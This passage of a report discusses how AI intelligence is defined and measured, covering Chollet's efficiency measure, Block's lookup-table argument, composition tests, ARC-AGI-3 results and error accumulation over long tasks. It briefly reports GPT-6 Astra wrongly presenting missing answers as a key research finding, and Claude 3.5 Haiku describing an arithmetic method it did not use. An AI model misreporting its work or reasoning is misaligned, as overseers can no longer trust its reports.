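The result can also depend on which interface the evaluator picks. Legg and Hutter mention that rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a purely visual test would underrate them. Similarly, GPT-5 scored much higher on the hidden-token game when text accompanied the pictures. A model that scored between GPT-5's two results in both formats would beat GPT-5 on pictures alone and lose to it when text was added. Testing with several interfaces helps, but someone then has to decide how much each one counts.

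Finally, testing an agent through a fixed interface does not distinguish thinking from retrieving stored answers. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could do well on the measure by memorising what the ideal agent would do for enough steps. Legg and Hutter would call even an impossibly large table of answers intelligent if it succeeded in a wide range of environments, so anyone who disagrees needs a narrower definition.

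### Learning and accurate beliefs

In the four-level scheme, "intelligence" means only level 3, the process that creates and revises models, while "understanding" means the use of existing models. Under this definition, intelligence contributes to competence only indirectly, by improving the models that guide action.

A commenter on the post proposed a related distinction from philosophy, between epistemic and instrumental rationality. The commenter would use "intelligence" for epistemic rationality, the ability to form accurate, well-calibrated beliefs from experience. Instrumental rationality is the ability to choose effective means to one's goals. In this sense, a weak-willed person who knows exactly what to do but fails to do it can still be highly intelligent, and a system that only observed the world and understood it very well could be intelligent without having any goals.

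The author agreed that epistemic rationality matches level 3 very well, but the match is imperfect. A learner with limited time has to choose what to study, and the commenter counts that choice as an action, which belongs to instrumental rationality. The commenter also thinks effective action requires accurate beliefs, whereas in the four-level scheme the ability to learn builds on a system that already turns observations into actions.

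A test of epistemic rationality needs to measure more than calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. One forecaster gives a 30% chance every day. Another gives a 90% chance on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is much more informative. Its mean squared error is 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the first. This doesn't show that the second forecaster is better at learning, because someone else might have supplied its weather model.

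### Fluid and crystallised intelligence

Psychologists have long used a distinction that seems to offer a compromise, because it lets both sides of the argument keep the word "intelligence". Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal flexibly with new problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. An adolescent may have about as much fluid intelligence as an adult but less crystallised intelligence. The distinction also helps with Legg and Hutter's question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns quickly but knows little.

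The suggested names for levels 2 and 3 of the four-level scheme are "crystallised" and "fluid" intelligence. These names do not quite fit, because solving a new problem is a typical use of fluid intelligence, but the scheme places the hunter-gatherer's new way of getting fruit at level 2. An evaluator who used a test of fluid reasoning to measure level 3 would therefore give credit for compositional reasoning as well as learning.

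### Chollet's efficiency

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) offers the most developed of the narrow definitions, which is that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given range of tasks. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce skill with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. Given unlimited examples of any one video game, a table that matches each situation to the most similar one it has stored could play that game well, but it would be useless at anything else.

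This also explains why people stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a computer can do it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it with abilities that would be useful for many other things. We can't infer such abilities from a chess program's strength.

In outline, each task contributes the following amount to a system's intelligence:

value × expected value of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

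The value of a task is a judgement about how much it matters. The other terms describe how the system came to do it:

- Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during training, on the same scale.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing given the initial system and the shortest program that does perfectly in training.

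Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 on a task with a value of 1 and a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both have priors of 0.2. System A needs experience of 0.6, so it contributes 0.4/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.5. System B learns more slowly and needs experience of 1.4, so it contributes 0.4/(0.2 + 1.4) = 0.25. A is therefore twice as efficient as B at reaching the same skill.

These quantities depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so evaluators have to approximate them, as they do with K. The definition also changes what an evaluator grades. Chollet's example of an intelligent system is a training algorithm that produces game-playing networks. Each network is a "skill program", a product of intelligence rather than an intelligent system. A developer could therefore have a more intelligent training process but sell a less skilled network.

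Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet fixes the possible inputs and outputs in advance, so the legs objection does not apply. But Chollet rejects their single absolute scale because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are nearly optimal at finding short routes between a few points on a map, but poor at finding the longest route. Chollet thinks a measure should be tied to a chosen range of tasks, and proposes using the tasks that matter to people.

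### The umbrella-term objection

Another commenter objected to reserving the word "intelligence" for level 3. They argued that it is already an umbrella term for any cognitive capacity, so readers will bring the wrong intuitions to a definition that covers only one. They also suggested that people most often use the word for problem-solving like the fruit-picker's, which the narrow definition excludes. The author conceded that it was probably best to avoid the word for now, but had not found a satisfactory alternative.

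Expert usage supports the commenter. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 researchers that defines intelligence as a very general capability that includes reasoning, planning, problem-solving and abstract thinking as well as learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet does not claim that it does, and says that many definitions may be valid in different contexts.

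Scientists sometimes succeed in narrowing the meaning of an everyday word. In physics, a person who holds a heavy box without moving it does no work on it, however tiring that is. Physicists can use "work" this way without confusion because they agree on an exact definition and a unit. There is no comparable agreement on the narrow definitions of intelligence, which conflict with one another and with ordinary usage.

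### Generality and strength

The commenter who proposed epistemic rationality also distinguished the range of things a system can do from how well it does them. The program AlphaGo plays Go very well but can do nothing else. A larger version might play better without becoming any more general. Many animals, by contrast, can move, find food and learn in a changing world but are weak at abstract problems. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI puts generality and performance on separate axes for the same reason.

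A single score combines the two. Suppose an evaluator averages win rates over five games that count equally:

| System | Go | Each of four other games | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| Larger Go program | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| General player | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last two systems have the same average, although one is a perfect specialist and the other is mediocre at everything. Legg and Hutter's sum can also give two such systems the same score, but it covers so many environments that a specialist gains little from any one of them.

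The commenter attributes generality to a system's design and strength to its size. In this view, GPT-3 is more intelligent than GPT-2 but no more general, because the two language models have the same architecture. That division is too simple, because a larger model may manage kinds of task at which a smaller one fails completely. An evaluator can measure generality and strength separately without assuming that they have separate causes.

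### What the choice of word changes in a test

Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar card game. Program X, which knows a lot about other card games, scores 80 out of 100 at first and 84 after ten hours of practice. Program Y, which knows almost nothing about them, goes from 20 to 76.

| What "intelligence" means | What the evaluator compares | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals, with a fixed interface | Scores on this game and many others | X, if its lead is typical |
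| Learning new models | Improvement during practice | Y |
| Forming accurate beliefs | Predictions of the next card | Unclear from the scores |
| Acquiring skill efficiently | Final skill, allowing for prior knowledge and practice | Y |

Each meaning requires a different precaution. To compare success, the evaluator has to give both programs the same view of the cards and the same time to move. To compare learning, the evaluator has to allow for the fact that X had only 20 points left to gain. To compare beliefs, the evaluator needs the programs to output probabilities, because their moves alone do not reveal them. Chollet's definition is the most demanding because the evaluator has to know what information each program had beforehand. Chollet's benchmark, ARC, is meant to limit this problem by using puzzles that require only basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space.

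A buyer who wants a good card player today should choose X, while one whose games change every week might prefer Y. Both might ask for "the more intelligent program", so an evaluator would have to find out what each buyer meant before answering.

### The case for keeping "intelligence"

The ambiguity of "intelligence" is a reason to use the word carefully, but not necessarily to abandon it. People can measure something usefully before they agree on its exact definition. Legg and Hutter note that psychologists disagree about the details of the definition of intelligence but broadly agree on how to measure it in humans. Standard tests, used properly, measure approximately the same thing, and their results are stable and help predict academic success.

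Chollet's comparison with physical fitness also supports keeping the word "intelligence". Fitness is an informal idea that covers running, swimming, lifting and other activities. People who do well at one of these tend to do well at the others, so it makes sense to call someone fit without restricting the word to a single measure such as lung capacity. The general factor in AI test scores gives "intelligence" a similar use, although the factor may partly reflect the models' size or shared training data.

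"Intelligence" is a reasonable name for the whole family of cognitive abilities, but a capability level should be named after what its test measures. A fire service that wants to know whether a recruit can carry a hose upstairs tests exactly that, and does not rely on a general fitness score. Similarly, a buyer can check whether a program has reached level 3 in learning new card games, but not whether it has reached level 3 in intelligence.

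## Whether recall, composition and learning can be told apart by testing

A program that plays an unfamiliar card game well may have stored the right moves, worked them out from rules it already knew, or learned them through practice. These possibilities correspond to levels 1, 2 and 3 of the LessWrong scheme, and a single success, like getting the fruit out of the thorny tree, is consistent with all three. An evaluator who can choose many tests gets much more evidence, though there is an argument that no number of tests could rule out stored answers.

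### A table that passes any finite test

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation. People can type only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour, so a huge team could in principle list every string in which one side's replies make sense. The machine stores this list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next sentence in it. After each further reply, it does the same with the strings that begin with the whole conversation so far.

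Block's machine always has a sensible answer, but he thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own skill. The same design works for a test of any fixed length, so passing a finite test never logically guarantees that a system did more than look up answers.

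*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument, attributing the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) insists on ground rules for the thought experiment, such as requiring the table to be exhaustive and not to rely on vaguely imagined tricks. An evaluator can leave the nature of intelligence aside and ask only whether a particular system is retrieving its answers, a question for which the size of the table matters.

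### Why tables run out of room

Block considered the objection that the machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the argument is about the concept of intelligence. The objection still matters for evaluators, because they test machines that exist.

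Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a test such a machine could pass. Shieber assumes that speech carries about 16.7 bits of information per second, so there are about 2^(16.7t) possible conversations of t seconds. If the table needs at least one bit for each, a machine with N bits of storage can last for at most

t = log₂(N) / 16.7 seconds.

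Suppose the machine fills the universe and stores one bit in every Planck volume, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres on a side. N is then about 5 × 10¹⁸³, and the machine can keep up a conversation for 37 seconds, or 27 seconds after allowing for the time signals take to cross it. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds. Extra storage adds little time, because each additional second of conversation makes the table about 100,000 times as large.

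Tables also grow quickly for much simpler tasks. Suppose there are 20 operations on words, such as reversing the letters or removing the vowels, and each question involves applying five of them in a row. There are 20⁵ = 3.2 million such chains, so a table needs 3.2 million entries for every starting word, or about 10 trillion if the chains are ten operations long. A system that reasons compositionally needs only 20 rules and a way to pass the result of one to the next, whatever the chain's length.

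An evaluator can detect a partial table of stored answers without asking every question. If the evaluator draws chains at random after the system is finished, a system that has stored 1% of the answers will get about 1% right by recall. A high score therefore means that the system either stored most of the answers or can produce them without having stored them.

### Known parts, unseen combinations

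A test can separate recall from composition only if the system can do each step on its own. If it cannot remove vowels from a word, its failure on a chain that includes this step doesn't show how well it combines steps. The evaluator should therefore test each step separately first.

The combinations also have to be new, including the shorter ones inside a long chain. A system that has stored the results of all 400 pairs of operations can answer a chain of four with two lookups. It still has to combine the two results, but it is working with larger pieces. The difference between recall and composition is therefore partly a matter of degree. To show that a system can build from single operations, the evaluator has to keep some pairs out of its training.

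Finally, the evaluator should make the chains longer and see how accuracy changes. The table compares a system that can store 3.2 million answers with one that applies the rules and gets each step right 98% of the time.

| Length of chain | Possible chains | Best score from stored answers | Score from applying rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 100% | 90% |
| 6 | 64 million | 5% | 89% |
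| 7 | 1.28 billion | 0.25% | 87% |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 0.01% | 85% |

The system with stored answers does better on five-step problems but fails almost all six-step problems. The other system's accuracy falls slowly as problems get longer, because each step adds a small chance of error.

Success on long, new chains of steps is strong evidence of composition, but failure is harder to interpret. A system that can combine steps may still fail because it loses its place in the chain, reaches its output limit, or handles long inputs poorly. The last may have been true of the transformers that Delétang and colleagues tested.

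### Early experiments on composition

The best-known early test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). It asks a network to translate commands into actions. "Jump twice" becomes two jumps, for example, and "walk left" becomes a left turn and a step. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest:

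| Commands kept for the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations that include "turn left" | About 90% |
| Combinations that include "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last row, the networks had learned "jump" on its own and commands such as "walk twice" and "run twice", but they failed on "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier, probably because commands such as "walk left" had given the networks plenty of practice at producing left turns. The near-perfect score in the first row shows how misleading a random split can be, since almost every test command closely resembled one from training.

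Language models later did much better on SCAN. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Denny Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a version of GPT-3 with 14 examples of how to break a command into simpler ones and solve those in order. The model got at least 99% of the long commands right, compared with 16% when the prompt only showed it how to reason step by step. It may have seen SCAN in training, since the test had been public for years, but stored answers would have helped it under either prompt, so they don't explain the difference.

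*Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested models on combined questions and on the simpler questions that make them up. One combined question required models to give the calling code of Frida Kahlo's birthplace. A model might know that Kahlo was born in Mexico and that Mexico's code is +52 but still get the combined question wrong. The paper defines the compositionality gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets both parts right. For GPT-3 models, the gap stayed at about 40% as the models grew. Larger models knew more facts but were no better at combining the ones they knew. The gap narrowed when a prompt made the models ask and answer the simpler questions first.

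In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied longer chains, including multiplication, which consists of many single-digit steps. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and two four-digit numbers about 4% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. From the pattern of successes, they concluded that the models were largely matching pieces of a calculation to pieces from training, which is at best composition with large stored pieces.

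### Training models to compose

These results left open whether the models could learn to compose with the right training. *OMEGA* (2025) approaches this with mathematics problems that a program generates, so researchers control which skills a model has practised. It distinguishes three kinds of generalisation:

- Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder problem of the same kind.
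- Compositional generalisation combines methods that the model learned separately, such as finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials.
- Transformative generalisation needs a different way of thinking about the problem, such as working backwards instead of listing every case.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, clearly improved exploratory generalisation. It helped much less with compositional problems and hardly at all with transformative ones.

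Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) seemed to find the opposite in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented functions that transform strings of text and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them before. The model first learned each function separately with its definition in view. The researchers then hid the definitions and rewarded the model for correct answers. The model remained poor at combining functions if this second stage involved only single functions. If the stage included pairs, such as f(g(x)), the model improved at pairs it had never practised and at longer chains, where it had scored close to zero. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

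The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The compositional part of *OMEGA* trains each skill separately and tests the combination, much like the exercises with single functions. Both results suggest that practising the parts is not enough. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the model also had to learn how to combine them, and the results show that practice at combining some parts can carry over to others.

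Their design also comes closest to the ideal test, because the functions are new, the researchers know exactly which combinations the model has practised, and they can make the chains as long as they like. But a test with invented functions shows what a small model can do in a laboratory, not which parts of its ordinary behaviour are recall.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2025, set off a public argument about what failure on long chains of steps means. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made steadily harder. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy was high for small puzzles but fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the algorithm for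 solving the puzzle. Near that point, the models began to reason for less time, though they had room to continue.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed the models' failures to the tests. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. At ten tokens per move (a token is a short piece of text), the answer would take more than 300,000 tokens, far more than the models could write. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, models succeeded. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution, yet models were scored as failing when they didn't solve them.

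The objection about the river puzzle is decisive, but the one about output length is only partly right. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which was well within the output limits, and the models failed there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated the tests with these objections in mind. The models easily solved solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, but still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks.

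The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of composition. That remaining failure does not show that the models were only recalling solutions, because a system that makes one mistake in every thousand moves will complete seven disks 88% of the time but ten disks only 36% of the time, with the same grasp of the rules. The success with programs is weak evidence of composition, because the program for the puzzle is a standard textbook exercise that a model could know by heart.

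### Composition in the models of 2026

By 2026, it was clear that models could do more than repeat whole solutions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. Nobody had written these proofs before, so no system could have retrieved them. But a proof doesn't show how large the pieces the model had stored were, or how much of it came from new ideas rather than new combinations of those pieces.

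The ARC-AGI puzzles offer a more controlled comparison. They come from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and continue the ARC benchmark from 2019. In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format but requires more steps and several rules in sequence. The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) gives average human times of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task.

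Longer chains no longer make much difference to the best models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. In the foundation's yearly competition, where programs run without internet access, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

The foundation itself warns against reading too much into such scores. Every puzzle is unique, which rules out simple recall, but a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on its own reasoning. After millions of repetitions, any new puzzle is close to one the model has trained on. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a test of Gemini 3 in which the prompt contained only grids of numbers, yet the model's reasoning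 called 3 green and 6 magenta, matching ARC's colour code.

A model that isn't looking up answers may still be combining pieces so large and so well practised that little composition remains. This is a harder problem for evaluators than Block's table. To test whether a model can compose from smaller pieces, they have to combine familiar rules in unfamiliar ways. The Decoder describes a private benchmark of this sort, Guanghan Ning's Witness. Before making its first move, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks the pattern fits training on a particular genre of puzzle, though the benchmark cannot show what data Anthropic used.

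### Evidence from inside models

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Researchers can now check some of that process directly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" without writing an intermediate step, so it might be recalling a stored link between the two cities.

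Lindsey and colleagues found internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) for Dallas, which activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". To check that the middle step mattered, they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California. The model answered "Sacramento", which a stored link between Dallas and Austin could not explain. But they also found a weaker, direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using both composition and recall for the same answer.

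The model's arithmetic also mixes recall with calculation. To add 36 and 59, it estimates the total along one path and, along another, uses the stored fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead describes the school method of carrying the 1. A model's account is therefore poor evidence of whether it recalled an answer or worked it out.

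Work on models' internals also suggests a reason for the compositionality gap. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied questions such as who is married to the performer of the song "Imagine". A language model processes its input in a fixed series of layers. It tends to identify John Lennon in the early layers and look for his spouse in later ones, which may lack the machinery to find her. Biran and colleagues copied activity from a later layer into an earlier one, giving the model another chance to use what it had found. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such transfer produced the right answer. In those cases, the model had the parts but had too few layers left to combine them. Writing down the intermediate answer, as in the prompts of Press and colleagues, avoids the problem because the model starts again from the first layer.

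This evidence is stronger than any test score, because an intervention shows what an answer depends on. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method works much better on short questions with a clear middle step than on an hour of reasoning.

### How ARC-AGI-3 tests learning in use

Unlike these tests, ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires a system to learn after training. It consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told how to win. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine mechanics from earlier levels.

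A player therefore has to find out what the keys do and then use that knowledge in new combinations. To make the games novel, the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and compared the games with one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private. The private ones are harder and deliberately different in kind.

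The score depends on how many actions a system takes the first time it plays. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the system needs a, the system's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²,

with a cap slightly above 100%. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves that affect the game count. The score for a whole game is a weighted average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.

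Suppose a person needs 10 actions for each of five levels:

| System | Actions on levels 1 to 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 84% |
| B | 10, 10, 10, 20, 40 | 49% |
| C | 10, 10, 10, then fails | 40% |

A and B each take 90 actions, but A scores much higher because it explores early and then plays efficiently. The scores for individual levels are more informative than the total. A's level scores are what we would expect from a system that learns the game, while B's suggest that it understood the separate mechanics but struggled to combine them.

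The human standard is less demanding than the statement that people can solve 100% of the games may suggest. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two completed every level. The baseline h for a level also comes only from people who finished that level, rather than from everyone who tried it.

### From 0.5% to 100%

At the test's release, no leading model scored above 0.5%. The table shows how quickly scores rose. In the standard setup, a model carries only its selected notes from one move to the next. In the other, it also carries its earlier reasoning, and software condenses long histories.

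| Model | When reported | Standard setup | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mid-2026 | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Mid-2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal. The 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from OpenAI's own test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI describes the effect of the change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The increase from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold rather than threefold, so the two figures probably do not come from the same set of games.

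ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cleaner comparison. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% when it kept its reasoning. At medium effort, the scores were 38.6% and 98.4%. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It described the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

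### What a high score leaves open

A perfect score on a known game is not evidence of learning. To show this, the foundation published a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying moves that people made, which makes it a small, working version of Block's machine. Because replay can produce perfect scores on the public games, the foundation never reports those scores on its official leaderboard.

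The private games can't be directly replayed, but a system can still be trained on similar ones. The score counts actions within a game as experience but leaves out what a developer put into the model beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence also counts. Opus 5 came out after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on the skills and kinds of puzzle involved. A system that has played thousands of games with sliding blocks and hidden switches has less to learn from the next one.

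The interface can lower the score. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. People see shapes on a screen, while a language model may get thousands of numbers. If it cannot tell that a block has moved, it cannot learn what moved it. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees, because the right harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game without changing the format of the grid. The same harness left it at 0% on another game, so the harness supplied a strategy for one kind of game rather than a general ability to learn games.

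### Learning with frozen weights

GPT-6 Astra's weights do not change while it plays. Some people would say it therefore learns nothing and only applies a fixed procedure to a growing record of the game. Others would say it obviously learns, since it starts ignorant of the rules and ends by playing better than most people.

A model that does better when its prompt includes examples may be recalling something from training rather than learning from the examples. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct answers in the examples with random ones. Accuracy barely fell on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, because the examples mostly served to show what kind of task it was. But in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed every label, so that positive film reviews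 counted as negative. Large models followed the reversed labels, while small ones tended to stick to the usual meaning. The large models could not have got the reversed rule from training, so they took it from the examples.

An evaluator can use the same idea to show that information came from experience. Suppose a game has four keys for the four directions, and a random process assigns them after the model is finished. There are 24 possible arrangements, so a model has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the right one before it plays. If it soon presses the right keys in game after game, it must be getting the arrangement from its own moves. The evaluator can then delete the model's notes halfway through to find out where it keeps this information. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores is evidence of this kind, because the weights were the same and only what the model kept differed.

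No such test can show that learning requires a change of weights. Let a model with frozen weights W choose each action from its whole history, so that

action = f(W, history).

Another system starts with weights W₀ and updates them after each observation by a fixed rule. Its weights at any moment depend only on W₀ and what has happened so far, so its action is also

action = F(W₀, history).

The two systems can therefore behave identically, even though one stores its experience as text and the other as numbers. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this limit of behavioural tests. The equivalence also weakens the argument that a fixed procedure cannot learn, because the rule that updates weights is usually a fixed procedure too.

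In practice, a model's context has limited room and usually disappears when a task ends, while changes to its weights can last. But they don't always last. In test-time training, which produced the breakthrough on ARC-AGI-1 in the foundation's 2024 competition, a program adjusts a model's weights during the test. If the program restores the old weights after each puzzle, the model keeps nothing from it. A model with frozen weights can still keep information from one puzzle to the next if it saves notes in a permanent file.

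Systems also differ in what they write down. According to Faisal, the winners of the 2026 paper prize gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search the record with code. Such a record is closer to memory than to a revised model of the game. The agent in *Schema* (2026) instead learns an unknown environment by writing a program that describes it. If a key does something unexpected, an evaluator can read the program before and after to see whether the agent corrected it, as level 3 of the LessWrong scheme requires.

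### Which boundaries a test can settle

Evaluators can already test whether a system is recalling a complete answer or composing a new one, provided they know what it was trained on or can draw questions from a set too large to store. The results are less certain for commercial models, because their training data are mostly secret. A test can show that a model has not stored the whole answer, but it can seldom show how large the stored pieces are.

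Testers can also check whether a system uses information it could only have got from experience. Whether this counts as learning when the weights are frozen depends on the definition. This report's definition of learning in use does not mention weights, so a model that works out the rules of a game and applies them on the next level counts as learning. Someone who reserves the word for lasting changes can test for them by closing the session and giving the system the same game a week later.

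## Whether measured capability predicts competence in varied environments

A language model that can combine rules it knows and learn a new game by playing it may still fail at a job. Jobs have many steps that depend on one another, the model has to do them through a harness or a body, and the people who assign them tend to leave part of the goal unstated. Most benchmarks remove these difficulties or hold them constant, so a model can score high without being tested on a job's main difficulty.

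### How errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the model gets all 100 steps right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So it can apply every rule it knows almost perfectly and still fail most tasks of this length.

The odds improve greatly if the model notices its mistakes. If it catches and repairs a share c of them, the chance that a step stays wrong is 0.01 × (1 − c):

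| Share of mistakes repaired | Success on 100 steps | Success on 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A system that corrects nine in ten of its mistakes can take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. If it corrected none, halving its error rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise its chance of completing 100 steps only to 61%.

Code is fairly easy to check, because if it doesn't run, something is wrong. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days as they wrote, tested and reviewed code, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop. This must have taken far more than 1,000 steps, so the agents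 presumably fixed most of their serious mistakes, or made mistakes that didn't stop the system from working.

A mistake in research may produce no error message. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra tested other models. Astra set the models' token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then wrongly treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models' capabilities.

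### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord turned this reasoning into a model of time horizons in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, where the task's length is the time it takes a human.

Let λ be the failure rate. The chance of getting through a short interval Δt is about 1 − λΔt. A task of length t contains t/Δt such intervals, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − λΔt)^(t/Δt). As the intervals shrink, this approaches

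S(t) = e^(−λt).

At the 50% horizon h, S(h) = 1/2, so λ = ln 2 / h and

S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

Success therefore decays like a radioactive material with a half-life of h. Doubling the length of a task from h to 2h lowers the chance of success from 50% to 25%. To find the horizon for another success rate p, set S(t) = p and solve for t:

t = h × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if h is 12 hours |
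|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 10 minutes |

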